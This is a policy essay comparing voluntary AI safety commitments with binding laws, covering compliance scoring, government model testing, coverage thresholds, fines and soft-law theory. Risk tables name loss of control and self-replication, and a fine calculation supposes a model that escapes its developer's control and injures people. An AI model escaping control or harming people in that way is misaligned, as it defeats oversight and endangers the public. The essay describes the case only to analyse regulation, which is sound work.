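In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to red-team major new models before public release, using both their own staff and outsiders. The tests were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems and self-replication. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, reward people who report flaws, and publish the results of safety tests.

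The wording leaves companies a lot of discretion. They promised to "work toward" sharing information and "invest in" cybersecurity, but the commitments set no level of danger at which they must stop. The July version covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a model that only matched GPT-4 was not covered. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best one. Fortune (2023) pointed out that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold companies accountable.

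The commitments also have an uncertain end date. Companies intended to keep them until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. President Trump's revocation of the 2023 executive order did not end them, but a signatory could now argue that the EU AI Act or California's SB 53 has replaced them.

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for "intolerable" risk, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, according to Longterm Wiki. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reports that more organisations had joined by February 2025. However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges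 whether it has reached them.

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published a code of conduct in October 2023 through its Hiroshima process. The code lists 11 actions on subjects such as risk management, security and transparency. Companies signed the White House commitments but not this code. Since February 2025, they have been able to answer a questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes the answers. The answers make companies easier to compare, but they are self-reported.

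| Promise | Main request on grave risks | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Red-team major new models; protect weights; publish test results | Nobody appointed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and stop if safeguards cannot keep risk below them | The company, with outside involvement where appropriate |
| G7 code, 2023 | Assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life | Readers of the companies' published answers |
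| Testing agreements | Let government experts test models, often before release | The government institute, within the access it gets |

### Scoring the White House commitments

The most detailed evidence on compliance comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had an insider-threat programme, and scores all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, available by 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately made each of the 480 judgements and agreed on 363 (about 76%). The whole team settled the rest.

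The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspected that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what companies would have done anyway.

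Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none earned all three points. Only Anthropic reported an insider-threat programme. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The higher figure does not fit the company scores, because eleven zeros and at most two points for each of the other five companies give an average of no more than 20.8%.

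The overall average also does not show how few companies gave evidence on the gravest risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming in all the areas the commitments listed. They were also the only two with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. By contrast, the average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically.

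### What public evidence cannot show

A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish reports, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so promises about weight security are a poor fit for them.

A point can also be too generous, because it rests on the company's own description. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against those steps. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partnered with a child-safety group, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of sexual exploitation. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, listing what they did and what they changed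 because of it. This would help show whether the promise had any effect, which is the hardest question to answer.

More recent assessments are discouraging. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what developers disclose on 100 indicators, gave companies an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, though the averages are not strictly comparable because the index changed some of its questions and the companies it rated. More worryingly, Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reports that only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition comprehensively evaluated risks before releasing their model.

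Companies have also changed their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found weakened promises to pause, and a compliance score does not capture changes in what companies promise. Anyone judging the Seoul commitments therefore has to compare successive versions of each framework as well as check conduct against the latest one.

### Promises missed, weakened and kept

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental version in March 2025 and published its model card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that the model had undergone safety checks, including by outside testers.

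The White House commitments required reports for "all new significant model public releases" but set no deadline and did not mention experimental versions, so Google had an arguable defence under the wording. But a safety report is most useful before people start using a model, and the public could already use Google's model.

In April 2025, OpenAI openly weakened a promise by revising its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company's reasoning has some force, since one developer's restraint achieves less if a competitor offers the same dangerous ability. But if every developer adopts such a clause, the least careful one can lower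 the standard for the rest.

A month later, Anthropic kept a promise that made its product worse for some customers. In its framework, it had committed to stronger protections once a model might substantially help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. Anthropic could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with tighter security for the weights and with filters that block dangerous answers. Such filters use extra computation and sometimes stop legitimate scientific work. Anthropic said it was acting as a precaution and had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. The case shows that a company will sometimes accept a commercial disadvantage without a legal duty to do so, although cancelling the model would have been a far larger one.

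### Government testing by agreement

Government testers can see information that isn't in any public document. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and four major developers agreed at that month's Bletchley Park summit to allow testing of their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

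Cooperation improved after that. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. Safety improves when a company fixes a flaw before launch, but a study of public documents would mostly miss such fixes.

However, the institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and a company's willingness may not be enough. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Britain regained access after 17 days. No published American law required the companies to comply, but they had reason to avoid a dispute with the government, as they did under its voluntary framework. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on early access.

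An agreement to test a model also leaves open what happens if the result is bad. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The institute can warn the company, but the company decides whether to release the model.

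### How a promise can gain legal force

A public promise may expose a company to new legal risks. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A developer that advertised a safety test it never ran could face a similar case. California's attorney general is making a related argument under state law in his suit against OpenAI, alleging that the company misled the public about its safeguards.

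Securities law protects investors in much the same way. If a company makes a false statement about safety that would matter to a reasonable investor, regulators or shareholders may be able to sue. But courts often dismiss cases about vague or optimistic statements, and many safety promises are both. A court can test a specific claim such as "we limit access to the weights to these employees", but "we invest in cybersecurity" is nearly impossible to prove false.

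These laws punish deception, so they do little about a company that changes its promise openly. OpenAI's April 2025 revision would be hard to challenge as deceptive because the company published it. The laws also protect consumers and investors, but the victims of an engineered epidemic might be neither.

A contract can make a company's promise easier to enforce. A government that buys AI services can require safety tests in the contract and stop paying if the company does not run them. But customers can also push for weaker terms, as the US Defense Department did in its dispute with Anthropic.

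The most direct way to make a company's promises binding is a statute that requires it to follow what it has published, as California's SB 53 does for large developers' safety frameworks. Britain planned a similar law. According to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025), a key aim of the proposed bill was to make companies keep their voluntary agreements to submit frontier models for government evaluation before release. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had made such agreements.

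### Britain's choice of agreement before statute

Before the Labour Party took office in July 2024, Peter Kyle, then its technology spokesman, said it would "move from a voluntary code to a statutory code" and make developers release their test data, Silicon UK reported. The party's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Computing's *IT Essentials*. Ministers planned a short bill for autumn 2024 but did not introduce it. In March 2025 Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons technology committee, warned that the delay might reflect a wish to align with the Trump administration.

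Two parliamentary committees called for legislation in the autumn of 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposed a single AI regulator with power to impose sanctions, and prior approval for some high-risk systems. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), is mostly about discrimination, privacy and remedies for people harmed by AI. The business committee focused on frontier models and identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting or any power to demand access to a model or halt its release, and weak controls on models that companies use internally.

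The government has not ruled out a law. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the business committee's chair in a September letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. He compared the AI Security Institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them.

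The comparison supports his view that expertise matters, but it also supports his critics' argument. The 1833 act gave the inspectors a legal right to enter factories, but the AI Security Institute has no equivalent right, although it has over a hundred technical experts.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims:

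- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations. He indicated that international principles should come before a domestic AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has set no timetable for such a bill. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This duty would fall mostly on the likely victims of an attack by AI agents, and Burnham accepted that the bill does not fully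 address AI.

There is a reasonable case for seeking international agreement first. Most leading models come from American and Chinese companies, and a British law could not stop someone from downloading open weights published abroad. Common standards would also spare developers from repeating similar tests in each country. But the G20 summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before then. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute warned on the day he spoke that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Even if the compact bound governments, developers would have a legal duty only where national law gave them one.

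Britain could require testing of closed models without waiting for the G20. It could apply its rules to any company that offers a model in the country, as the EU does, and make access for the AI Security Institute a condition of offering one. A company might respond by launching later in Britain or not at all, and the White House could still object. But the company would then have to weigh an American request against a British legal duty, which it did not have in September 2026.

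## Risks, scope and penalties compared

While Britain decides whether to bind AI developers by law, other governments keep adding rules and agreements. President Trump and six AI companies signed one of the newest, a safety accord, in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the audits are to be independent and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

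The thresholds below are in training operations unless the table gives another test.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Risks named | Threshold | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order 14110 (2023) | Agencies; developers through Commerce | CBRN, cyberattack, evading control | 10²⁶; 10²³ for biological-sequence models | Report training and test results | Commerce | $10,000 and a year in prison | Revoked January 2025 |
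| EU AI Act | Developers on the EU market | "Systemic risks"; examples only in a recital | 10²⁵, equivalent capability or designation | Assess and reduce risks; report incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Nobody; companies may sign | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation | As in the AI Act | Write and follow a safety framework | Commission, through the Act | None of its own | In use |
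| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | CBRN, autonomous cyberattack and crime, loss of control | 10²⁶ | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 10²⁶ | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Attorney general; financial services department | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from January 2027 |
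| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | As in California | Modelled on California's | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| US order 14409 (2026) and its framework | Agencies only | Cyberattack | Classified cyber benchmark | None for companies, which may offer early access | None | None | In force; framework unpublished |
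| US export-control law (2018) | Exporters, including any company Commerce writes to | Foreign military and intelligence use | None | Obtain a licence when Commerce requires one | Commerce; prosecutors | $1 million and 20 years in prison | In force; no court ruling on online access to models |
| US accord with six companies (2026) | Nobody | Unintended access to systems | None reported | Internal controls and independent audits | None; board planned | None reported | Signed September 2026 |
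| White House and Seoul promises (2023–24) | Nobody | CBRN, cyberattack, self-replication | Each company's own | Test models; set limits on risk | None | None | Still standing |
| China's AI and cybersecurity rules | Providers of online services in China | Banned content, threats to national security | None | Control content; pass a security assessment | Cyberspace Administration | 10 million yuan ($1.4 million); suspension | In force |
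| China's Framework 3.0 | Nobody | CBRN, loss of control, misuse of open models | None | Recommendations only | None | None | Released September 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI companies serving Korean users | Risks to life, safety and rights | 10²⁶ plus other criteria | Assess and reduce risks | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won ($21,000) | In force; no fines before 2027 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Companies that develop, provide or use AI | Crime, data leaks, copyright infringement | None | Cooperate with government measures | Government, without sanctions | None | In force |
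| Council of Europe treaty | States that ratify it | Discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democracy | None | Protect rights from AI's risks | None with power to fine | None | Not in force |

### Where the duties converge

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine documents as of June 2026: six American state laws and bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers should write a safety framework, publish it (with redactions if necessary), assess their models' risks and reduce those risks. Eight also call for security measures such as protecting model weights, and seven protect whistleblowers.

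Most of the documents require incident reports, but the deadlines differ. California normally allows 15 days and New York 72 hours. The EU code allows 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A developer with customers in all these places would have to prepare for the shortest deadline that might apply.

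There is much less agreement on duties that would stop a company from doing something. California's vetoed SB 1047 was the only one of the nine to require a way to shut a model down. New York's legislators removed a ban on releasing dangerous models. Outside checks also remain disputed. Of the three enacted state laws, only Illinois's requires them. The EU code requires outside evaluation but excuses a developer whose model is similar to one already considered safe, or who cannot find qualified evaluators.

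CSIS attributes the convergence to the small number of people and companies involved. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. The same few developers lobbied on nearly every text. Because of this overlap, the nine documents are weaker evidence that the four duties work than nine independent decisions would be.

The sample is also mostly American and includes no Asian law. South Korea's act clearly contains two of the four duties, since companies must assess and reduce risks, but they send the results to a ministry. Japan's act contains none.

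A company can formally meet all four duties with a poor framework. CSIS calls the shared measures a minimum and cites a rating by SaferAI, a group that assesses companies' risk management, in which no developer scored above 34%.

### Three invented models

CSIS finds that the documents differ far more in which models they cover. Three invented models show how much this matters:

- a general model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations;
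- a biological model trained only on genetic sequences, with 5 × 10²³ operations;
- a hacking model, which is a general model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations that is exceptionally good at breaking into computers.

California's and New York's laws and South Korea's safety duties cover none of these models. The Illinois law probably doesn't cover them either, since Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as closely modelled on the other two state laws.

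The EU AI Act covers the general model, which has five times the computation needed for the presumption of systemic risk, so its developer would have all four duties in Article 55. The model has half the computation needed to trigger the duties in *California SB 53* (2025), but that could change after release because the law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The California duties would begin if the developer added more than another 5 × 10²⁵ operations of such training.

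Many models probably fall into this gap. CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates from May 2026 that put three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those estimates, California's law covered only models from xAI and OpenAI. The estimates probably miss some models above 10²⁶, since Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models took fewer operations than that, which implies that some took more. Sexton also counted more models above 10²⁵ than Epoch AI did. But all these sources suggest that the EU's threshold covers several times as many models as California's.

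The biological model exceeds the 2023 US order's separate threshold for biological models, so its developer would have had to report it. No instrument in the table has replaced that duty. California and New York define a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The biological model meets none of these conditions, so neither law would cover it even if the states lowered their 10²⁶ threshold.

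The biological model would probably fail the generality test in the EU's AI Act, although CSIS writes that the Act's basic duties apply to all models above 10²³ operations, which would seem to include it. The Commission can designate smaller models, but only if they are general-purpose. China's rules on generative AI cover text, images, audio and video for the public, so they would probably not cover a laboratory tool that designs genetic sequences.

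The 2026 US order could cover the hacking model because coverage depends on cyber capabilities, not computation, but the developer can keep the model out by never offering it for assessment. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. An open version of the model would be outside the framework in any case.

Under the EU's binding rules, the Commission can designate the hacking model as a systemic risk even though its training used only half the computation that triggers the presumption. Exceptional hacking skill would be a strong argument for designation, but the Commission first has to learn about it. Until then, the developer would have only the basic duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, unless the model's overall capabilities already matched those of the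 most advanced models.

The 2023 order's reporting duty depended on computation, so the hacking model's developer would not have had to report. California's law encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

China's content and security rules would cover both the general model and the hacking model if a company offered them to the Chinese public. Japan's vague duty to cooperate could apply to the developers of all three models.

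A government that wanted to cover all three models would need a general compute threshold, a power to designate smaller models and a separate rule for biological ones. The EU has no separate biological rule. The 2023 US order had one, but it could not require reports on a small model just because the model was good at hacking.

### The fine for one unreported incident

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in yearly worldwide revenue. One of its models, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, escapes the company's control and seriously injures several people. The company does not report the incident to any authority. The incident would be reportable in California and New York as loss of control causing bodily injury, and in the EU as serious harm to people's health.

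The calculation assumes that New York's law is already in force, that one unreported incident is one violation, and that any fine the authorities impose is the maximum. It also assumes that proper monitoring and reporting would cost $5 million, and that the company weighs only this cost against the expected fine. If *p* is the chance of the maximum fine, *F* its size and *C* the cost of compliance, the fine deters the company when *p* × *F* exceeds *C*. In the EU, *p* must therefore exceed $5 million ÷ $600 million, or 0.83%.

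| Jurisdiction | Maximum fine | Share of revenue | Chance needed to outweigh $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $600 million | 3% | 0.83% |
| California | $1 million | 0.005% | Never outweighs it |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | Never outweighs it |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | Never outweighs it |
| South Korea | About $21,000 | 0.0001% | Never outweighs it |
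| Japan | None | 0% | Never outweighs it |

In California, complying would cost the company more than the fine, even if it were certain to be fined. South Korea's fine is even smaller, and the company could avoid it by obeying a correction order.

The EU result assumes the maximum fine, which the Commission might well not impose for a single failure. At a tenth of the maximum, $60 million, the necessary chance rises to 8.3%. The fine would still matter to a company that expects leaks or whistleblowers, but one confident that nobody would find out might take the risk.

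The California result depends more on how the courts count violations. SB 53 sets the fine "per violation" according to severity but does not define where one violation ends and another begins. It lists failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement and breaking the company's own framework as separate grounds for a fine. A cover-up could involve all three, for a total of $3 million, which is still less than the assumed cost of compliance. The total would exceed $5 million only if there were at least six violations.

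In New York, three violations could cost $7 million if a court treated the second and third as repeat violations. That total would deter a company that thought the chance of paying it was above 71%.

A court could in theory count each day that a developer fails to report an incident as a new violation, and California's fines would then exceed $5 million within a week. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a daily penalty of $1,000 for a large developer that fails to file a disclosure statement about its identity and owners, but no daily penalty for an unreported incident. This suggests that New York's legislators did not intend the incident fine to grow each day.

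Earlier versions of the state laws would have deterred more. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A 50% chance of a $10 million fine would have matched the $5 million cost of compliance. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that SB 1047 capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If the computation for a model cost $1 billion, the fine for a first violation could have reached $100 million, and a 5% chance of that fine would have matched the cost of compliance.

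### Lawsuits, reputation and restrictions on sale

The calculation leaves out the compensation that injured people could seek. They could sue under ordinary liability law, and New York's act expressly preserves rights and remedies under other laws. A jury could award far more than $1 million, particularly if the company had hidden the incident. An employee who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger might also sue. Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law lets the employees it covers seek court orders and attorney's fees.

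Damage to the company's reputation is harder to estimate. A developer that sells to hospitals, banks or governments could lose contracts worth many times the California fine if customers learned that it had concealed an injury. That risk does little to deter a company that expects the incident to stay secret. State authorities may still hear about it, since California and New York must both let members of the public report incidents.

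Orders that restrict sales can cost more than fines. If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, it would lose about $11 million for each day the Commission kept all its products off the market. Eight weeks of lost revenue would slightly exceed the maximum EU fine. An order against one model would cost less, and some customers would switch to another of the company's products. New York bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the act's penalty for doing so is $1,000 a day.

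The US government's withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted about 19 days. If a model earned $10 million a day (an invented figure), a withdrawal of that length would cost $190 million in sales. That is 190 times California's maximum fine for one violation and almost a third of the EU maximum in this example. The true loss could be smaller, because Commerce allowed some access after two weeks and customers could have used the company's older models.

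Commerce imposed that withdrawal under export-control law, not under the voluntary order. But if a developer believed that refusing to join the voluntary system raised its chance of a similar withdrawal by more than 2.6 percentage points, cooperating at a cost of $5 million would be cheaper.

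## Can a non-binding instrument treat a risk more seriously than a law?

A voluntary instrument carries no penalty of its own, so it comes last in any comparison of fines. Someone who worries mainly about biological weapons might still think better of the 2023 US order than of the EU AI Act. The argument for that view has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An instrument is serious about a risk to the degree that it names the risk, sets specific tasks to deal with it and commits expertise to those tasks.
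2. The 2023 US order did all of this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
3. The articles of the EU AI Act did none of it.
4. The order was non-binding, and the Act is binding.
5. Therefore a non-binding instrument treated CBRN risk more seriously than a binding law did.

Convergence Analysis's comparison of May 2024 supplies most of the evidence for this argument, although the group itself wanted mandatory requirements.

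### Testing the premises

The premise about the US order is largely sound. Biden named the weapons, gave departments deadlines and set a separate threshold for biological models. But only Congress can appropriate money, so the departments had to do the work with their existing staff and budgets.

The articles of the EU AI Act do not name CBRN weapons or set tasks on them, but the Act does provide for scientific expertise, through an independent panel that can alert the Commission to dangerous models. A general duty can also cover a risk without naming it. Laws against murder do not mention nerve agents, but this does not mean that legislators took them lightly. General wording even has an advantage over a list, because it covers dangers that the drafters did not foresee. The benchmark in the 2026 US order is too specific, since it covers only hacking.

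Still, a general duty leaves each developer to work out which dangers to test for, and a developer that never thinks of pathogens may honestly believe it has complied. The EU's code of practice mostly closed this gap in July 2025, but only for the companies that signed it. The code does nothing about models trained only on genetic sequences or about suppliers of synthetic DNA, and the US order dealt with both.

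The order ended more than six months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, so no developer was subject to both at the same time.

The order was also partly binding. Its biological threshold, which could be cited as evidence of how seriously Biden took biological risk, was part of a binding duty to report. Even without that duty, the order's work on CBRN weapons went a good deal further than the EU Act's single recital, so the conclusion still holds, though less strongly.

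Most of the disagreement is about the definition of seriousness. Suppose one government publishes a detailed plan on engineered pandemics, with a task force of virologists, but lets companies ignore it. Another passes a one-sentence law requiring companies to withdraw any model that helps someone make a pathogen. The first government is more serious by the definition above, but that seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because people usually judge seriousness partly by what someone is willing to give up.

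Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, a study of why states make agreements that do not legally bind them, note that having to win a legislature's approval can be a burden, but that taking on this burden lets a state show how much cooperation matters to it. An executive order needs only a signature. This difference is some evidence that the EU took AI risk more seriously, but it is weak evidence about CBRN weapons in particular, because most of the Act covers other things, such as AI used in hiring and medical devices.

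Treating a risk seriously may also require a duty and a consequence, depending on whom the government has to influence. A willing developer mainly needs detail, such as what to test and how, but an unwilling one will ignore that detail unless it has a duty to act and faces a consequence for failing to. Durability matters in both cases because this kind of work takes years. Biden's order required yearly stress tests of DNA screening, but the requirement lapsed nine months after the White House published the screening framework.

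### Six senses of "seriously"

The claim is easier to judge once the different things people mean by "seriously" are separated.

| Sense | 2023 US order on CBRN risk | EU AI Act and its code | More serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | A subsection of its own, plus parts of others | One recital; since 2025, one of four risks in the code | The order |
| Specificity | Deadlines, DNA screening, a biological threshold | General duty, with detail in the code | The order, by less since 2025 |
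| Resources | Several departments, within existing budgets | AI Office and scientific panel, for all systemic risks | Unclear |
| Stringency | Report the results of tests | Test for the risk and reduce it | The Act |
| Consequences | Small fine or a year in prison for not answering | 3% of turnover; withdrawal of the model | The Act |
| Permanence | Under fifteen months | Until legislators change it | The Act |

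Non-binding instruments have given frontier AI risks more attention and more specific treatment than laws have, especially in 2024, but they are not stricter or more permanent, and they do not carry heavier consequences. The same is broadly true in China, where the non-binding framework covers weapons and loss of control more fully than the binding rules do, but only the rules allow officials to suspend a service.

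Of these senses, stringency matters most. Attention and specificity are useful mainly because they can lead to later action. The Homeland Security study was supposed to recommend how to regulate dangerous models, and a later president or Congress could have acted on it. If nobody does, it is only a well-informed report. Stringency also needs specificity, because a regulator can hardly punish a company for skipping a test that no text describes. But a regulator can add detail to a binding duty later, as the EU did, while an agency cannot create that duty by itself, however well it describes the danger.

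### Speed, secrets and candour

Non-binding instruments have practical advantages that the definition leaves out, most obviously speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine a model developer until August 2026, while Trump's agencies finished their voluntary framework in about two months. Discussing Trump's order against state AI laws in *The executive order that proved Brussels right?*, Scannell similarly contrasts legislation by the EU's institutions, which has democratic legitimacy but adapts slowly, with a president acting alone, who is fast and decisive but on fragile constitutional ground.

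A government can also act quickly with binding rules if legislators have given it the power in advance. The Commerce Department sent its mandatory survey to AI developers 88 days after Biden signed the 2023 order, because Congress had passed the necessary statute decades earlier.

Governments also know things about weapons that they cannot publish, in a statute or elsewhere, such as which step in making a pathogen defeats most amateurs. This is a reason to keep some tests of AI models classified, but it has little to do with whether companies may refuse them. Cleared experts can use such knowledge to test a model in private under a voluntary arrangement, and a law could require the same test while keeping its contents secret.

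Companies may also speak more freely when they are not handing evidence to a prosecutor. The James Madison Institute argues that the US government does not need coercive authority, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models before release under agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and many other leading laboratories have followed. This is evidence that companies will let officials examine their models. It is less reassuring about whether they will act on bad results, since that decision remains with the developer. A law can also protect candour, for example by limiting how a regulator may use what a company reports about itself.

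### Deeper promises in exchange for no penalty

A better reason to choose a non-binding instrument is that the parties may promise more. In *Why Isn't There More Soft Law?* (Opinio Juris, 2008), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman starts from a vague, non-binding declaration and considers two ways to strengthen it. Governments could keep it non-binding but state clearly what they expect of each other, or they could keep the vague wording and make it a treaty. The CBRN section of the 2023 order resembles the first approach, and Article 55 of the EU Act resembles the second. Guzman suggests that governments tend to prefer the treaty, but admits he has no satisfying explanation for this.

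Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, treats three features of an agreement as separate choices: its legal form (whether it binds), its depth (how far it requires governments to change what they already do) and its structure (its arrangements for monitoring compliance and punishing breaches). Depth and structure vary by degree, but for Raustiala an agreement either binds or it does not. Abbott and colleagues treat obligation as a matter of degree too. Raustiala's view better fits a company facing a fine, since the company is either subject to the duty or not.

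An agreement's legal force, the depth of its obligations and the strength of its monitoring can trade off against each other. Governments that insist on a binding text may have to accept shallower obligations or weaker monitoring to get everyone to sign. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 was legally binding, but it codified cuts in nuclear weapons that the American and Russian presidents had already announced. The Basel Accord of 1988 on bank capital has never had legal force, yet many countries wrote its standards into their own banking rules. Guzman and Meyer agree with Raustiala that non-binding agreements will often change behaviour more than binding ones. A government that accepts a non-binding agreement should be able to get more demanding promises in return.

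American AI policy offers some support for the idea that a non-binding instrument can treat a risk more seriously than a law. Legislators in California and New York gave up some of their laws' strictest provisions, while companies promised at the Seoul summit to hold back models with intolerable risks, which no American frontier AI statute requires. But oversight of the Seoul promise is weak, because the companies judge themselves. The promise may also require less change than it appears to, since companies might have held back a plainly catastrophic model without it.

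Raustiala's trade-off also rests on consent, which makes it a poor guide to domestic law. States normally have to be offered something before they agree to be bound by a treaty, whereas a legislature can bind a company that objects. Companies still have bargaining power because they can lobby, threaten to leave or delay a launch, and the American bills show how much this can achieve. But the EU still adopted a binding duty to reduce risk, backed by large fines, so the trade-off is a tendency that legislators can resist.

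### Why states choose soft law

Guzman and Meyer define soft law as non-binding rules and promises that still shape what others expect. They give four reasons why states use it, three of which help show when it suits AI.

The simplest use of a non-binding rule is coordination, where no penalty is needed because nobody gains by breaking the rule. Developers and governments could agree on a common format for reporting vulnerabilities in this way. An agreement to hold back a profitable model is different, because a company that breaks it gains customers from those that keep it.

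Another reason to choose soft law is to limit the losses from a breach. A treaty deters more breaches than an informal promise, but the breaches that still happen do more damage to the parties, through retaliation and lost reputation that benefit nobody. States should therefore choose soft law if this extra damage outweighs the benefit of preventing more breaches.

A calculation with invented figures shows what this means for catastrophic risks. Suppose a company breaks a voluntary promise 10% of the time and a legal duty 5% of the time, and each breach does harm *H*. Enforcing the law after a breach also wastes $1 billion, for example through litigation and the withdrawal of useful products. The expected loss is 0.10 × *H* under the promise and 0.05 × (*H* + $1 billion) under the law, so the two are equal when *H* is $1 billion. If a breach does $500 million of harm, the promise is better,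 because the expected loss is $50 million under the promise and $75 million under the law. If a breach does $10 billion of harm, the expected loss is $1 billion under the promise and $550 million under the law, so the law is much better, and an engineered epidemic could do far more harm than that.

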